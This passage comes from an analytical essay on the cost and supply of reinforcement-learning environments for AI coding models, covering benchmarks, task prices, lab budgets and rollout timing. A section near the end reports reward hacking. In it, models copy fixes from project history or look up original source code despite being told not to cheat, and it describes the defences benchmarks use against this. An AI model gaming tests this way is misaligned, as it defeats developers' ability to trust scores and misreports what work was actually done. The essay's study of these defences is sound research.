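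This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The same pipeline could generate training data, as the researchers point out, so models can already do part of the test-writing that Barnett and colleagues worried about. The tests are about as thorough as those the programs' developers wrote, but they still leave gaps. For the PHP programming language's interpreter, they run 62% of the lines of code, compared with 65% for the developers' tests. A model could make mistakes in reproducing what the other 38% does without lowering its score.

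The other benchmark, *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI built with METR, has only 25 programs but allows much longer attempts. When the first results came out in April, Rein (2026) presented them as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI thinks a person working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

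Opus 4.7 was solving 56% of MirrorCode by late June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the largest programs, and that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. On ProgramBench in May, none of nine models passed all the tests for any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The two benchmarks use different programs, and ProgramBench's lower scores may partly reflect its limit of six hours or 1,000 steps per attempt.

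Both benchmarks use public code that the models have probably seen in pretraining. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they had memorised. This suggests that the benchmarks test more than recall. In training, though, a model that partly remembers the source code would get a full reward for recalling it.

### How much software it would take

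Gotree also shows why the effort of developing a program is the wrong measure of the effort of replicating it. Wheeler's formula, which gave 8,000 person-years for Red Hat Linux 7.1, gives about 3.7 person-years for 16,000 lines. Epoch's figure of 2 to 17 weeks is between 1/90 and 1/11 of that. Copying a finished design is much quicker than creating one, because nobody has to decide what the program should do or write versions that get thrown away.

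At Epoch's rates, 6,000 continuous years would require between 77,000 and 657,000 programs the size of gotree, or 1.2 to 10.5 billion lines of code. The whole Fedora 9 distribution had 204.5 million lines. The estimated range is uncertain because it is based on only one program and an estimate of human time. Even so, Red Hat 7.1, which Barnett and colleagues offered as comparable to the whole training programme, would probably supply only a small part of the code needed.

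Open-source code may well run to billions of lines, but far less of it consists of self-contained programs that always give the same output for the same input. A builder can make several tasks from one program, as Epoch did when it created 132 tasks by asking for each of 22 programs in six languages. This multiplies the task time without adding much variety.

Writing new programs avoids the memorisation problem but loses most of the savings. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what a program does without its source code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours developing its 19 programs, which average about 17,000 lines. That is an average of at least 260 hours per program, within the range that Epoch's estimate implies for rebuilding a program of that size. If every task needed that much preparation, builders would work roughly one hour for each hour of task time.

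### What a task is worth

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues argued that laboratories should pay much more per task because an RL run uses so much compute on each one. They expected rollouts to reach half a million tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI then charged for Grok 4's output, each such rollout would cost $7.50. If a run uses a task five times, with 64 rollouts each time, the compute for that task costs $2,400. They argue that the customer price is the right one to use because the laboratory could have sold the same compute.

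Suppose a model learns half as much from a $200 task as from a $2,000 task. If each task also takes $2,400 of compute, two $200 tasks cost $5,200 in total and one $2,000 task costs $4,400. If each takes only $100 of compute, the totals are $600 and $2,100. The $2,000 task is the better buy when compute costs more than $1,600 per task.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that a hard software task needs 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 of compute per training run. The guess also appeared on Redwood's blog. The whole range is below the break-even point, although using the task in several runs could take the upper end past it. Greenblatt had not seen the Mechanize post when he wrote this. After a commenter pointed it out, he agreed with its direction but thought it overstated spending on the average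 environment in the coming year by a factor of ten or more.

The commenter asked where the difference came from, noting that hard agentic tasks often use millions of tokens. Greenblatt answered that laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, and that customers could easily pay three times what the compute costs the laboratory. He accepted that the gap was smaller for the hardest tasks alone. He also expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they can quickly buy more chips from an established industry but can't increase the production of good tasks as fast.

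Some of the costs from the 2026 benchmarks support one side of the disagreement, and some support the other. The next table multiplies each cost by the 320 attempts that Erdil and colleagues assume.

| Source of the cost | One rollout | 320 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, lower end | $0.10 | $32 |
| Greenblatt, upper end | $1 | $320 |
| Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench, average | $3.81 | $1,219 |
| Erdil and colleagues | $7.50 | $2,400 |
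| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ProgramBench, average | $27.09 | $8,669 |
| Opus 4.7 on gotree | $251 | $80,320 |
| One of MirrorCode's largest tasks | $2,600 | $832,000 |

The cheapest attempts on ProgramBench cost $0.03, but those models stopped after about 15 steps and solved nothing. Greenblatt's figures now look too low for whole programs, and Erdil and colleagues' figures also look too low for a program like gotree. Greenblatt's may still be right for the average task if most tasks remain short.

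The two views would lead a laboratory to buy very different sets of tasks. The table covers a laboratory with $1 billion of RL compute, on the assumption that Erdil and colleagues would have it spend as much on tasks as on compute ($1 billion), and Greenblatt a tenth as much ($100 million).

| View | Compute per task | Tasks covered | Price the laboratory could pay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | $2,400 | 417,000 | $2,400 |
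| Greenblatt, upper end | $1,000 | 1 million | $100 |
| Greenblatt, lower end | $10 | 100 million | $1 |

A budget of $1 per task is too small to pay people to write each one, so a laboratory at the bottom of the table would need software that generates tasks in bulk.

The views are closer when compared by total task time, because cheap rollouts are usually short. At 1,000 tokens per human minute, the 417,000 tasks in the first row would take a person about 400 years of continuous work. If Greenblatt's laboratory pays a third of the customer price for its tokens, his two cases come to about 380 and 3,800 years.

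The first row also raises a problem for the original projection. Six thousand years of tasks with half-million-token rollouts would be 6.3 million tasks. At $2,400 each, they would cost about $15 billion, plus about another $15 billion for compute over their lifetime. If Erdil and colleagues are right about how much a task should cost, laboratories either spend far more on tasks than anyone has reported or train on much less than 6,000 years' worth.

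### Whether better environments would cause a jump

Greenblatt also disputes the idea that good environments would bring a sudden leap in capability. Some of the people he was answering expected one because they blamed the modest results of early RL on poor environments. He thinks that better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvement is one of the many advances needed to keep progress on its existing trend. If laboratories now put more effort into environments, they take it away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

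Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at large scale, and possibly the scaling up of pretraining that began with GPT-1. Barnett and colleagues rely on the second as their precedent, so Greenblatt does not rule out another break. But he treats it as a specific claim that needs evidence, and he found little in public. He thinks a laboratory should keep buying better tasks as long as they repay their cost, and has no reason to rush towards 6,000 years in the hope of crossing a threshold.

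### What laboratories pay

Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Erdil and colleagues had forecast that prices would reach "a few thousand dollars" within a year, but the interviews took place before that year was up, so they don't settle whether the forecast came true.

An environment that supports many tasks has its own price. SemiAnalysis reports that a working copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, these prices come to $100 and $1,500 per task, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

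Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones, according to two founders of environment companies. Vendors have a strong reason to resell, because a second copy costs them almost nothing and tasks lose value as models improve. In autumn 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimated American vendors' sales of training data to Chinese laboratories at roughly half a billion dollars, of which RL environments are only a part. Because vendors can sell the same task to several laboratories, adding up the laboratories' spending would overstate how many distinct tasks exist.

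The best-known figure for one laboratory's budget comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the next year. That sum would buy the following amounts of task time.

| Price per task | Tasks | If each takes half an hour | If each takes eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | 285 years | 4,600 years |
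| $2,000 | 500,000 | 29 years | 460 years |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | 3 years | 46 years |

To get 6,000 years of task time for $1 billion, the laboratory could pay only $19 per hour, or about $150 for a full day's work. Only long tasks at the lowest reported price come near that rate, and long tasks are usually expensive.

Even $1 billion is small compared with Anthropic's spending on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that the company used at least $5.93 billion of compute on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. Half a year's share of the $1 billion, or $500 million, would be at most about 8% of that. This looks closer to Greenblatt's one-tenth than to equal spending, but the comparison is loose because the filing doesn't separate RL from other research, and Anthropic may have spent more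 or less than the $1 billion under discussion.

So the budget has room for more tasks. The interviewees said the bottleneck was quality control as production grows, because finding experts is easier than supervising them. One worried that contractors would secretly use a language model to do the work.

### Tasks made by models

Models and scripts can already do most of the work of building bug-fixing tasks. SemiAnalysis describes an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 code changes submitted to public projects. It selected those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, and a language model worked out how to install each project. The pipeline kept a task only if some tests failed before the fix and all of those tests passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. If each task took an hour, they would provide 2.4 years of continuous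 work.

Another method has a model introduce bugs into working code, so it does not need recorded fixes. It can produce many more tasks per project, though the bugs are less like the mistakes people make. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train V3.2, so automation had reached tens of thousands of tasks by the end of 2025, still far short of millions.

Erdil and colleagues think that generating tasks cheaply produces narrower tasks with weaker scoring, and that laboratories will turn instead to experts who spend months on a subject. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are useless because their makers had a model write them and didn't fix the bugs.

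Greenblatt is more open to automation but expects it to arrive gradually, with models helping people build mediocre environments well before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a good new class of environment, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to do it unaided. He expected that around 2028. ProgramBench is fairly consistent with this view. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, wrote tests for 200 programs, but people designed the procedure and the checks on its output. If this division of labour spreads, the price per task could fall far below $200 for software, where a working program supplies the right answers. It would fall less in medicine or law, where an expert still has to say what a good answer is.

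### Scoring that a model can exploit

A flawed test can do more harm in training than in a benchmark. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes without doing the task while the other 15 attempt it and fail, that rollout gets an advantage of about +3.87, and the algorithm makes the trick more likely. Developers call this reward hacking. In a bug-fixing task, for example, a model may look through the project's later history and copy the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment.

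To measure how often models take such shortcuts, Yang, Lieret and colleagues repeated their test with internet access. They told the models not to cheat and had nine AI judges inspect each attempt. The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks for these models, so a developer couldn't rely on them to remove rewards for cheating. The main benchmark blocks internet access instead.

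In MirrorCode, Epoch blocks other shortcuts in similar ways. It scores the finished code in a separate system that lacks the original program, so a model can't pass by calling the original. It also hides about a third of the tests, which defeats a program that only stores the expected outputs. An agent that Epoch instructed to cheat failed to do so. These defences suit software that prints text, but they are harder to apply to tasks like making a slide deck or writing a business plan.

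Strict scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct program. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing one rare case in a command for editing dates, but under an all-or-nothing rule they would get the same reward as an empty file. None of the nine models tested on ProgramBench in May 2026 solved a task, so under that rule every advantage would have been zero and the models would have learned nothing. Partial credit restores a signal, but Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how much of a program works.

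### How long training would take

A model improves between rounds of rollouts, so longer rollouts allow fewer improvements in a given time. R1-Zero went through 650 rounds in 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. The table shows how long 650 rounds would take if each had to wait for one slow rollout.

| Longest rollout in a round | Rounds per year | Time for 650 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (R1-Zero's average round) | 29,000 | 198 hours |
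| 14 hours (Opus 4.7 on gotree) | 626 | 1 year |
| 7 days (limit on Epoch's current leaderboard) | 52 | 12.5 years |
| 19 days (one of MirrorCode's largest tasks) | 19 | 34 years |

More chips don't do much to shorten a long rollout, because its steps have to happen one after another. A developer can update the model whenever any rollout finishes, without waiting for the rest. But with hourly updates, the weights would change 168 times before a week-long rollout was scored, and the algorithm would then be correcting decisions that the current model might no longer make.

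A reader of Greenblatt's post on Redwood Research's blog asked whether training a model for month-long work would require environments that run for a month. They wouldn't need to run that long if models work faster than people. On gotree, Opus 4.7 was 6 to 49 times as fast as Epoch's estimate for a person. At those speeds, a model would do a month of human work (160 hours) in 3 to 28 hours.

The total volume of practice is easier to handle because rollouts can run in parallel. If agents work three times as fast as people and make 16 attempts at each task, a laboratory could get through 6,000 years of task time in one year by running 32,000 rollouts at once. SemiAnalysis says some laboratories' systems can already run more than 10,000 environments simultaneously.

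A laboratory that wants hundreds of rounds within a few months therefore has to do most of its training on tasks that a model finishes in an hour or two. Using shorter tasks makes the supply problem worse because more of them are needed. Six thousand years would take about 329,000 tasks of 160 hours, but 6.6 million tasks of eight hours. The eight-hour tasks would cost $1.3 billion at $200 each, or $13 billion at $2,000 each.
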